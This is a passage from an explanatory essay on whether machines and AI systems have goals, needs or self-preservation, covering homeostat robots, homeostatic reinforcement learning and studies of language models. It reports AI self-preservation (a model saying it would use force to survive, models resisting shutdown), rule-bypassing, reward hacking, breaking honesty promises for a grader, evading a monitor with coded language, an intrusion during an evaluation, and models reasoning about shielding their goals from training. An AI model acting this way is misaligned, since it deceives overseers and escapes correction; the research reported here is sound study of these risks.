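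Ashby also speculated about a mobile homeostat that would seek bright light. Battle describes building one in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. The robot's program checked conditions every three seconds and chose new random connections between sensors and motors if the light was too dim. It counted a set of connections as stable if they lasted a minute. Many stable solutions made the robot spin on the spot, which kept the light constant. Another sent it backwards around the lamp once every 6.7 seconds. The program required only that the robot have enough light, though someone watching it circle might think the lamp attracted it.

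### A body that can be harmed

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose machines that could come to harm. They observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals these are. In their view, an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its own overarching goal. Organisms pursue this goal through homeostasis, and in organisms with minds, feelings reflect how well the body is doing. Man and Damasio think that a machine with a similar process might acquire something like feelings, which would motivate it and help it evaluate its behaviour.

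Man and Damasio think a machine's body matters because sensing an internal state is little use unless something can go wrong with it. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a robot has no need to worry about itself if people keep its wires connected and its power on. A robot with soft, sensor-filled skin could detect a cut that threatened its insides and start a repair. They expect such a robot to find new ways of protecting itself, and so to discover basic goals and values that nobody designed.

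This is plausible for goals like avoiding sharp edges, which the robot could learn from experience. But these goals would be means of staying intact, and if engineers had programmed the robot to stay intact, that goal would be an assigned one. The proposal requires the goal of staying intact to come at least partly from the robot's vulnerability rather than from its programming.

Such a machine would always have a reason to protect itself, unlike the billing agent, whose reason to stay on ends with its job. Man and Damasio acknowledge that stories about robots often end badly for the robots' makers. They propose empathy as a safeguard, because they think a robot would behave ethically if its feelings depended on people's feelings. But empathy would restrain a threatened robot only if people's distress mattered more to it than the danger to itself, and empathetic people do not always put others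 first.

### A network that depends on what it classifies

Man and Damasio later tested a small part of the idea with Hartmut Neven of Google. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), they trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits. The digits could change the network's learning rate, which determines how much it alters its numbers after each example. A low rate makes the network slow to learn anything new, while a high rate may make it overwrite things it had right.

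Digits from 0 to 4 lower the learning rate, and digits from 5 to 9 raise it. After every hundred images, the network can "ingest" the digit it has just classified or reject it:

1. The network labels the digit, say as a 7, so the program predicts that ingesting it would raise the rate from 0.0050 to 0.0055.
2. The program makes two trial runs over the last hundred images and their correct labels, one at each rate.
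3. If the run at 0.0055 is more accurate, the network ingests the digit and the new rate takes effect. Otherwise the rate stays the same.

To make the task harder, Man and colleagues kept changing the labels. For example, they might relabel every picture of a 0 as "nine" and every picture of a 9 as "zero", which also reversed the pictures' effects on the learning rate. They compared the self-regulating network with one whose learning rate never changed and one whose rate changed at random, running each version twenty times. They repeated the experiment with pictures of clothes.

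With no swaps, the constant network was the most accurate. The self-regulating network was slightly worse, and remained close up to about ten swaps in each pass through the training images. At 500 swaps, or one for every hundred images, the constant network fell nearly to chance, which is 10% for ten digits, while the self-regulating network continued to improve. The random network's results varied widely. In another test, the frequency of swaps rose and fell like the seasons. The self-regulating network had the best average accuracy, but it raised its learning rate when swaps were frequent and mostly failed to lower it again when they became less frequent.

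Man and colleagues conclude that vulnerability can benefit a learner. Their results show that adjusting the learning rate helps when labels keep changing, but not that the network has to be vulnerable. To show that, Man and colleagues would need to compare it with a network that ran the same trials every hundred images without having to ingest anything. Such a network could try both a higher and a lower rate each time, so it would probably do at least as well. They also did not compare their network with standard methods that adjust learning automatically, such as Adam, though they argue that these may rely on outdated information when labels change. They mention two other limits: the images were simple, and they trained the network on the same ones many times.

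The network may also be less vulnerable than it sounds. Man and colleagues say that it can mispredict a digit's effect by misidentifying the digit. But in their published pseudocode, the program applies whatever change it predicted from the network's label. If the network mistakes a 2 for a 7 and ingests it, its learning rate goes up, as it would for a real 7. Even a misidentified digit therefore has only the effect included in the trial run.

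The design still improves on the robot that Froese and Ziemke criticised, whose inputs counted as hunger and thirst only because an observer labelled them that way. In this design, a bad learning rate makes the network worse at its task regardless of how an observer labels it.

### Reward as the relief of a need

Reinforcement learning normally leaves it to a designer to decide what earns reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the state of the body instead. They list the body's regulated variables, such as glucose and temperature, and give each one an ideal value, called its set point. The drive *D* is the distance between the current state and the set points:

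*D*(*H*) = (Σ |*h*\*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

*h*ᵢ is the current value of variable *i*, *h*\*ᵢ is its set point, and *m* and *n* control the shape of the function. When both are 2, *D* is straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive, *D*.

Suppose an agent has one variable for food and one for water, both with a set point of 10. If its state is (6, 7), the agent is 4 short of food and 3 short of water, so the drive is √(4² + 3²) = 5. A meal that adds 4 to the food variable brings the state to (10, 7) and the drive to 3, so the reward is 2. The reward for the same meal depends on the agent's state before eating.

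| State before the meal | Drive before | State after the meal | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 7), hungry and thirsty | 5 | (10, 7) | 3 | 2 |
| (6, 10), hungry only | 4 | (10, 10) | 0 | 4 |
| (2, 7), very hungry and thirsty | 8.5 | (6, 7) | 5 | 3.5 |
| (10, 10), satisfied | 0 | (14, 10) | 4 | −4 |

A meal is worth more to a hungrier agent and less to one that is also thirsty, and it has negative value for one that is already full. Keramati and Gutkin use such patterns to explain how animals behave. By contrast, a chess program's reward for winning is usually the same no matter how many games it has already won.

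They also prove that an agent that maximises its reward will keep its body as close as possible to the set points, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. If γ is the discount rate, the total reward is

Σ γᵗ(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁) = *D*₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ*D*ₜ₊₁

The agent can't change its starting drive, *D*₀, so it can increase the total only by reducing its later drives. If γ were 1, the last term would vanish, and going from a drive of 5 to 9 and then to 0 would earn the same total as going straight to 0, even if a drive of 9 were nearly fatal. With γ at 0.9, the direct route earns 5 and the dangerous one earns −4 + 0.9 × 9 = 4.1.

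An agent of this kind can also act before anything is wrong, whereas an ordinary thermostat turns on the heating only after the room has cooled. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a distinctive signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, every day for eight days. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agents learned to do the same.

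In the original model, an agent that reached its set points could stop acting for good, because its internal state would never change by itself. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues made the state drift continuously in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), so their simulated agent had to keep acting. The agent also tired and needed rest. It began with no information about how its body would respond to its actions, but learned to behave in ways that helped it survive. This is closer to Jonas's needful freedom, although the body was only a set of numbers in a program.

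*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), describes simulated agents that learned to move their whole bodies without any reward for moving, because they had to get to food. It also cites a study in which the method worked on a physical robot. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the theory might extend beyond bodily needs, for example to people who treat a financial target as a set point. They consider it promising for robots because it does not depend on a reward system outside the agent's body. The reward is indeed calculated inside the body, but researchers still choose the variables and the set points.

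### Habits and free energy

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, want artificial agents to be the source of their own needs and goals. They begin with Froese and Ziemke's requirements of constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. Engineers have found it very hard to build a robot that physically produces itself, so some enactive researchers have turned to habits. Smoking, for example, strengthens the patterns in a person's nerves, muscles and surroundings that lead to more smoking. The habit sustains itself even though it harms the body, and it may die out if the person stops. Kiverstein and colleagues call this self-sustaining organisation sensorimotor autonomy. A robot that had it could find situations good or bad according to whether they helped its habits continue.

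This account avoids assuming that every norm comes from metabolism, but it may be too broad, since a candle flame also keeps itself going. A habit would also need adaptivity to be a good candidate for a source of goals.

Kiverstein and colleagues hope to express these ideas mathematically with the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. According to this principle, anything that keeps its organisation must spend most of its time in a limited range of states. A fish, for example, is usually in water and is unlikely to be on land. The theory measures this improbability as "surprise", −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the state. A state with probability 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprise of about 6.9. Keramati and Gutkin note that drive, as they define it, can also be understood as the improbability of the body's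 state.

An organism cannot calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. But it can reduce free energy, a quantity always at least as large as surprise, by adjusting its internal model to fit its sensations or by acting to get the sensations its model predicts. For example, an animal whose model predicts normal blood sugar will eat when the level starts to fall.

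The principle also applies to things that clearly have no goals. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam tend to fall into step, and mathematically, each "infers" the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore distinguish these from systems that choose between courses of action by estimating how much free energy each will lead to. Their example is a simulated bacterium, designed by Tschantz and colleagues, that balanced getting to food against finding out what its movements did. It tumbled while it was still learning from tumbling, then ran when it expected to get more food by running. Kiverstein and colleagues consider the bacterium to have sensorimotor autonomy but not biological autonomy.

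Di Paolo and others object that organisms change in lasting ways, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly or a person learns a skill, while a system that keeps returning to the same states keeps no trace of its history. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that an agent that explores has to keep leaving its settled patterns, and that anything that learns a model retains the effects of its past. This reply is reasonable for learning, but less clearly covers metamorphosis.

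Aguilera and colleagues object on more technical grounds. In the simple linear systems they studied, the mathematics applied only if agent and environment influenced each other symmetrically, but an agent is supposed to have more control than that over its interactions with the world. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that a model can describe a system accurately over the long run even if the system sometimes violates the model's assumptions. But if agents violate those assumptions precisely when they take control, the model leaves out what enactive theorists most want to explain.

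Other critics point out that a cell makes its own membrane, whereas the modeller draws the statistical boundary that the theory puts around a system. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest drawing a boundary around each component and showing that each component's activity keeps others in the states they need. The whole would then maintain itself. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built the formal models, so the proposal is still only a plan for describing machines with needs.

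### Goals that evolved in a computer

A simulated creature can seem to have goals even if very little is going on inside it. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes digital creatures that evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each had two sensors, two motors and up to four other elements that could connect them. Fifty separate populations evolved for 60,000 generations through random mutation and selection for handling the most blocks correctly. Thirteen of the populations produced creatures that never made a mistake.

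An observer would naturally say that these creatures were trying to catch small blocks. In seven of the thirteen populations, signals passed only from the sensors towards the motors. In the other six, some elements also affected each other. Albantakis argues that this difference matters for goals, although both kinds of creature did equally well.

Albantakis bases her argument on integrated information theory, a controversial theory of consciousness. According to the theory, a group of elements forms a single entity only if every part affects the rest and the rest affects it. A quantity called Φ measures how much information would be lost by dividing the group. Φ is zero in a one-way network, and Albantakis concludes that any boundary around the "creature" is drawn by an observer. If the creature is not a single entity, nothing can matter to it, so it has no intrinsic goals. She does not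 claim that the other creatures have such goals either. Their integrated part had as few as two elements, and she thinks intrinsic goals would require vastly more.

People who judge goals by behaviour would say that both kinds of creature have the goal of catching small blocks. Albantakis could accept this, since her argument concerns only intrinsic goals. But that argument depends on a theory that many researchers reject, and she accepts that a large enough one-way network could in principle perform any task. Evolution did favour more integrated networks when the blocks were harder to tell apart and the creatures needed more memory, which suggests that integration is useful as well as theoretically interesting.

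None of these creatures needed the blocks, however, since catching one did not feed them and missing one did not weaken them. The program only gave low scorers fewer descendants. A fox that misses a rabbit may also leave fewer descendants, but it goes hungry too. Man and colleagues similarly criticize earlier simulations, in which designers removed unsuccessful agents without ever putting the agents' own workings at risk.

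### Whether a set point is a need

In the example with food and water, someone could change both set points from 10 to 20, and the agent would learn to eat and drink more but be no better or worse off. By contrast, an animal can be harmed by a change in its target temperature. Kelkar (2021), in *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, describes how an infection leads the brain to raise this target, which causes a fever. If the target rose to 45 degrees, the body might reach it and then die, because its proteins would stop working. The animal needs to stay within a certain range whatever its brain is aiming for, so its target can be wrong. The agent's target can't be wrong in this way, which makes it an assigned goal that happens to be about an internal variable.

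One way to tell a need from an assigned goal is to change the target and see whether reaching the new one harms the system. By this test, the homeostat did not need its magnets to rest at the center, because it would have worked just as well with them resting somewhere else. The digit network is harder to judge. Nobody gave it a target learning rate, and a bad rate does impair it. But the rate affects only how well it classifies digits, a task its designers chose, and the network continues to exist however badly it does this. A robot's need for power passes the test more clearly, because a robot whose program treats a nearly empty battery as full will soon stop.

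Something can have a need without having a goal, as the steel bridge did when it was at risk of rust. A robot that learned to look for a charger before its battery ran out would have both a need and a goal that served that need. Its engineers chose to give it a battery, but they did not have to decide that running out of power would be bad for its activity, because that follows from how the robot works. The robot did not choose this need, just as an animal does not choose its need for water.

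Jaeger would not consider this enough. The robot does not make its own battery or rebuild its circuits, and if it runs flat, someone can recharge it, so losing power is more like fainting than dying. An engineer could raise the stakes by storing everything the robot had learned in a memory that faded without power, but a backup would lower them again. How much a machine has at stake may therefore depend on whether people keep copies and spare parts, as well as on its design. It would depend less on people if the machine could repair itself and find its own energy, but a machine that could also make its own parts would be close to what Jaeger means by an organism.

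Kelkar takes a much broader view of homeostasis, in which career goals, habits and even the intention to raise a hand are variables that the brain regulates. He proposes agents that start with a few variables supplied by the builder and learn others from them. Behaviour can be described this way, but doing so removes the contrast that step 2 depends on. The billing agent's assigned goal would count as homeostasis, with a set point of zero mismatched records, even though nobody had given the agent a need.

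If having something at stake means being vulnerable to damage and acting to prevent it, engineers can probably build machines for which step 3 is false, and simple robots may already come close. If it means producing oneself, as Jaeger requires, none of the machines described here has anything at stake. Under either definition, giving a machine needs would not make all its goals its own. A warehouse robot that needed power would have something at stake in finding a charger but not in moving boxes. If it could charge only after moving enough boxes, moving them would matter to it as a means of keeping its power, as a dull job matters to someone who needs the wages.

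## Whether present AI systems have goals of their own

A language model has no battery to recharge and no set point to maintain. If it has a goal, the goal probably came from its instructions, its training or a character it is playing. These sources are easy to confuse. Suppose a billing agent refuses to delete any records, even obvious duplicates. The user may have told it to keep everything, in which case it will delete duplicates once someone removes that instruction. Training may have left it reluctant to delete data, in which case it will also be reluctant with other databases and users. Or it may be playing a cautious engineer, in which case it will delete records freely when a prompt describes it as a reckless one.

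A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of a lasting goal. The evidence would be stronger if the agent aimed at the same outcome in many settings, kept doing so when it was instructed otherwise, and had internal states that researchers could alter to change the aim.

When a model keeps doing something it was told not to do, that alone may not show that it has a goal. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The testing company, Irregular, explicitly prohibited the model from outputting code it remembered from training. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced such code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular interpreted this as bypassing a rule to get the expected answer. That may be right, but the model may instead be bad at suppressing what it remembers. Testers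 could investigate this by making the remembered code useless for the task. A model that had the goal of answering correctly should then stop reproducing the code, while one that reproduced it out of habit would probably continue.

### The role-play account

In 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in the journal *Nature* that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. Its training and prompt lead it to continue the conversation as a helpful assistant would, but the same network can also play a villain. They give the example of twenty questions, where a human player chooses an object before the questions begin but a model doesn't have to. If the user generates the model's last reply again, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. They suggest thinking of the model as maintaining many possible characters at once and narrowing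 them down as the conversation continues.

On this account, beliefs and goals belong to the character a language model plays. An actor who plays Hamlet also has wishes of his own, but the model may have none.

The account makes experiments harder to interpret. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in fictional scenarios that encourage it. The model may be trying to give someone a false belief, or it may have taken the scenario as an instruction to play a deceptive character. A model that announces an ambition in a conversation about ambitious machines may likewise be playing a character.

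The role-play account convincingly explains conversations in which one sentence can change what the model seems to want. It is less clear what the account rules out for an agent that plays the same character for months. If the billing agent acted as a cautious engineer in every session, and this caution determined which records were kept, the distinction between playing a cautious engineer and being one would be of little practical use to its employer.

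A goal could also come from training and belong to a character the model plays. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" to mean mostly high-level features that a network uses to simulate personas, and does not claim that models feel desires. If reward training strengthens these features along with the outputs they produce, it changes which characters the model tends to play and what those characters want. Researchers can test whether a goal belongs to the character by changing the character and seeing whether the goal remains.

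### Whether models' choices form stable preferences

If a model has goals, it should prefer some outcomes to others with some consistency. In early 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested this by giving language models many pairs of outcomes and asking which they preferred. They then looked for a set of scores that would predict the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average value μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing A over B is

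Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If A has an average of 1, B has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose A about 84% of the time. A model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would fit no set of scores well.

Larger models' choices contradicted each other less often and fitted the scores better. Mazeika and colleagues could also partly predict the scores from activity inside the networks. Some apparent values were ones that no developer is likely to have wanted. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that a life in the United States was worth less than a life in several other countries.

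But a forced choice produces an answer even when the model has no preference, and a small bias can look like a value when added up over thousands of answers. In later work on cultural values, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers varied a lot with the format of the question, and that a model's views on some cultural matters poorly predicted its views on others. This is a serious problem for the claim that models have stable preferences, because a person who values some lives more than others should still do so when the options are laid out differently. The growing consistency of larger models still needs an explanation, but they may have learned a more consistent picture of what people say about such questions.

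A better test would make the model give something up. In 2024, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues had models play a simple game for points, but told them that the highest-scoring option came with pain. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly chose the points when the pain was mild and gave them up when it was severe enough. Making trade-offs is part of having preferences. But the pain was only described, and a model predicting how a sensible person would play would also give up the points.

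Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) tested how hard models work towards a goal they are given, using tasks that required collecting information, thinking carefully and carrying out a plan. They measured each model's abilities on smaller parts of a task, estimated how well it could do if it used those abilities fully, and compared this with how well it actually did. For example, a model may be able to measure blocks accurately and stack them, yet build a short tower because it stops measuring too soon. Most models fell short of what they were capable of, by an amount that was fairly consistent from task to task, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. This is evidence that the pursuit of an assigned goal depends on something in the model as well as on the prompt, but not that the model has another goal it would rather pursue.

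### Whether models seek reward

Training can leave a system with a goal that its developers did not intend. In a well-known example, a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the coin is always on the right. Similarly, a language model might learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever gets a high score from the automated process that grades its work. These aims lead to the same behaviour whenever that process gives high scores to what users want.

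*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that hacked its reward by going round in circles to collect points, though it had no concept of a grader. A model might also seek reward without hacking, for example if it saw that it could rig some software tests but did the work properly because it expected a grader to notice the rigging.

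Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders by training them on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. They didn't put the new information in a prompt because a model might not have believed it, or might have guessed that it was being tested. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The documents described what each party preferred but not how AI systems behaved, so that a model could not simply copy the behaviour.

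The researchers needed the two parties to conflict because a model could otherwise assume that they agreed. In an early attempt, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns only that its grader likes something may conclude that users like it too.

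Højmark and colleagues then gave each model a task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The models were two checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training, from a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capability and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
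|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later checkpoint was therefore far more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. The earlier checkpoint broke its promise much less often in both conditions than it had before reading the documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent regardless of what they said about the grader, but this doesn't explain why the difference between the conditions was so much larger at the later checkpoint.

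They found a similar trend with preferences that have no moral significance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. To compare habits that start at different rates, they used log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is how often a model follows a certain style. The measure of reward-seeking is then

log-odds(*p* when the grader likes the style) − log-odds(*p* when the grader dislikes it)

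with the other party holding the opposite preference each time. If a model uses double quotation marks 80% of the time in one condition and 50% in the other, the result is about 1.4. On average over 14 coding evaluations, this number rose during o3's training when the grader was one of the parties. When the conflict was between other parties, such as users and European law, it changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, and not just to any authority it read about.

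Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

This is better evidence of a goal than a model's remarks about itself, because the model's behaviour changes with its belief, as we would expect if it had a goal. Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, which found that the model's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the network's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, which suggests that the representation helped to produce the behaviour.

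The finding may not apply to all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This may be because Olmo 3 had too little reward training or is not capable enough to reason well about graders. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They also expect a model to seek reward more in some contexts, such as coding tasks that resemble its training, than in others. Reward-seeking therefore seems more like a strong tendency in certain circumstances than a single overriding goal.

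Meinke, who also worked on the o3 experiments, is less cautious and thinks that models now quite generally seek reward. One of Meinke's examples is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Meinke argues that the agents were applying a more general aim to a new situation, since training had presumably never rewarded them for this. The independent evaluator METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. If so, the incident is a good example of behaviour directed at one outcome in an unfamiliar setting. But some of that aim may have come from the evaluation task the agents were given. Agents looking for a scoring system during ordinary work that no one was scoring would be clearer evidence of a lasting goal.

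### Why varied training may favour a general aim

Developers train models on many kinds of task, and this may encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, an essay that explores the idea with a simple mathematical model, divides a system's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it does not. If *p* is the share of attempts that involve such reasoning, its average reward is

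*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

where *S* is the average reward for attempts that involve reasoning about reward, and *L* is the average for the rest. Suppose *p* is 0.01, *S* is 0.7 and *L* is 0.5. The average is 0.502, so reasoning about reward hardly affects the total at first. But because those attempts do better, training makes them more common. Meanwhile, practice improves the ordinary methods. If *L* catches up with *S* while *p* is still small, there is no longer any pressure to reason about reward.

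The variety of training tasks affects whether a model first learns methods specific to each task or a general habit of working out what the grader wants. If 10,000 attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task instead of one, the model gets only ten attempts to practice the methods for each. The habit could be useful in all of them, so what the model learns about it in one task can help in the next. In the essay's simulations, the rarer the habit was at the start, the more varied training had to be for it to become dominant.

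Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on language models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

Working out what graders reward is not the only skill that is useful across many training tasks. Arithmetic is useful too, and so is working out what a user wants. If graders mostly reward what users want, a model that tries to help users could do as well as one that tries to please graders. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour equally, and describes the emergence of any of them as far from certain. The variety of training tasks is therefore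 a good reason to expect general aims, but a weaker reason to expect a particular one. Training would favour reward-seeking more strongly if graders often rewarded things users would not want, because only a model that seeks reward would get it in those cases.

### Reasoning about training

Some models also reason about how their present behaviour will affect later versions of themselves. Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed this while reading records of standard tests, as they describe in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that if it did something harmful, training might reinforce the action and make similar ones more likely. At other times, it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman had not tried to produce such reasoning, and the tests did not mention training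 or future models.

Protecting goals in this way is unusual because it goes beyond the task. A later model's behavior is irrelevant to a billing agent whose only goal is to make two sets of records match. The goals GLM-5.3 was protecting seemed to be ones it thought its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to protect goals its developers did not want. It could behave well in training to keep those goals from being changed, then pursue them afterwards.

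Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of earlier habits of reasoning about tests and rewards. A model that often reasons about what will earn a reward may start to reason about how the reward will change it. Another explanation comes from the role-play account. Models learn from text that discusses how training changes AI systems, and a thoughtful AI character in such a text might well worry about those changes. Both explanations could be true, since reward training could have strengthened a character the model had already learned from the text.

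OpenAI found similar reasoning in one of its internal models during training. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, or wrote requests for its outputs to receive a negative reward or be left out of training. In other cases, its reasoning covered what training might reinforce, but it went ahead anyway. So the reasoning doesn't always determine what the model does, and a written concern about future models is not enough to show that the model has a goal. Experimenters could edit the reasoning to test whether it influences the model's behaviour, as they could with an agent's written plan.

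### Why a model's goals are hard to identify

People usually explain an animal's behavior by its beliefs and desires. If a hungry dog walks past a cupboard of food, people can infer that it probably does not know the food is there, because they know that hungry dogs want food. Smith and colleagues observe that such inferences are much harder with language models. Biologists can usually assume that an animal is trying to feed, flee, fight or mate, but it is unclear what drives a model has, if any. Researchers must therefore guess its beliefs and goals together.

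Suppose the invoicing agent reports that its repair is finished although one test is still failing. It may want the user's approval and believe that nobody will check. It may want to give an accurate report and believe that the failing test is unrelated to the repair. Or it may believe that the situation is an exercise and want to do whatever the examiner is looking for. Each combination explains the report equally well, and learning more about the agent's beliefs would not show which is correct unless its goals were also known.

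Changing the situation can help, but with a language model, a new sentence in the prompt might alter what the model believes, give it a new role, or change how it wants to behave, and these can be hard to tell apart. It is also hard to catch a chatbot acting against what it says, because it does little besides produce text. For this reason, Smith and colleagues think agents may be better subjects. If an agent says it has backed up a database and then deletes the only copy, the deletion is evidence against what it said.

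Even a well-chosen action by an AI system may have a simple cause. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to deceive the monitor, or it may only have acquired a reflex to write critically about some people. They compare this reflex to the behaviour of a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without thinking about what its owner believes.

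The experiment on o3 avoids part of this difficulty. Højmark and colleagues trained a belief about the grader into the model, so they did not have to guess what it believed. If the model's behaviour changes with that belief, the remaining explanations mostly involve caring about the grader in some way. However, models sometimes failed to recall the new information during a task. The method also can't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

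### Whether an unintended goal is the model's own

If the later o3 checkpoint had the goal of satisfying its grader, that goal was assigned in the sense that training produced it. But this could have happened without anyone at OpenAI wanting the model to break promises for a grader's approval. A user who asks for a repair can explain its purpose and cancel the request, but no one has that role for a goal that training produced by accident.

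This is awkward for the view that a machine's intentions belong to its makers and users. When the invoicing agent corrects the rounding, it is easy to say that only the user intends the correction. But when a model breaks a promise that its makers wanted it to keep, its behaviour may not express any human's intention. Searle could answer, consistently with his argument about symbols, that there is then no intention at all, just as a broken thermostat doesn't intend to overheat a house. But a broken thermostat keeps overheating the house regardless of what anyone tells it about the owner's wishes, while the o3 checkpoint mostly kept its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

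Unintended goals fit more easily with theories that derive meaning from selection or learning. Reward training strengthens internal states that help a model earn reward, so a state that helped by indicating what the grader would score highly could acquire that indicating function, even if the developers never knew the state existed. The origin of a goal matters even less to those who judge goals by organisation and behaviour. They could say that the later checkpoint had the goal of satisfying its grader, at least on the tasks in the experiment, and that the earlier one had it to a much smaller degree.

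Jonas and Jaeger would object that a high reward does not feed the model and a low reward does not hurt it. This seems right about the model as a whole, but training does threaten some of its dispositions, because it weakens those that earn little reward. A disposition to seek reward tends to last through training because it leads the model to act in ways that earn reward, much as smoking sustains itself in an example from Kiverstein and colleagues. GLM-5.3's reasoning is perhaps a closer parallel, since the model sometimes chose its actions partly to keep a way of behaving from changing. But a smoker's habit weakens if the smoker stops, whereas a model's dispositions usually stay the same after training ends, even if it never acts on them. Any precariousness of this kind therefore exists only during training, and it depends on developers continuing to run the training software.

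A goal might also count as a model's own if the model chose what to reward. Zhong (2026) tried something like this with a small language model in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, which Zhong calls mostly a toy project. The model answered questions, many about itself, and then gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9 by whatever standard it liked. Zhong ran the training 60 times with the same starting model and the same questions in the same order, and the results all differed. One version loved the universe, another was loyal to the Party, and another wrote strings of hyphenated words. Some claimed to have feelings, although many of the models would answer "yes" to almost any question.

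No person chose these personalities, but it would be odd to say that the model chose them, because it started with no standard for what deserved a reward, and small random differences early in training probably had a large effect on the result. People also owe many of their values to accidents of birth and upbringing. Some of those values seem to become their own because they can consider them in light of other things they care about, and sometimes change them. Müller's definition of real goals similarly requires the system to recognise them as important after reflection. GLM-5.3 came closest to this when it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be, but it did so only occasionally, and it might have reached a different answer in the next conversation.

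## Whether present AI systems protect themselves, and why

In tests, AI systems sometimes resist shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The frequency varies greatly between models and situations, and the reasons are harder to establish. A model might be trying to finish a task that shutdown would interrupt. It might be imitating people or fictional machines, which often resist in the text it learned from. It might have misread its instructions, or it might have a survival motive.

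### What models say about their own survival

Whether a model says it wants to survive depends on how developers trained it. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked models what they would do if others wanted to take away something essential for the models' survival. A model trained only to be helpful answered that it would keep the thing secret and use force if necessary.

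They then trained models on a different principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". A language model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted the principle. A scoring model learned from these choices and supplied the reward. One resulting model answered that its role was "to serve humanity, not to ensure my own survival". Models trained this way also showed significantly less of what the researchers labelled "survival instinct" on multiple-choice questions.

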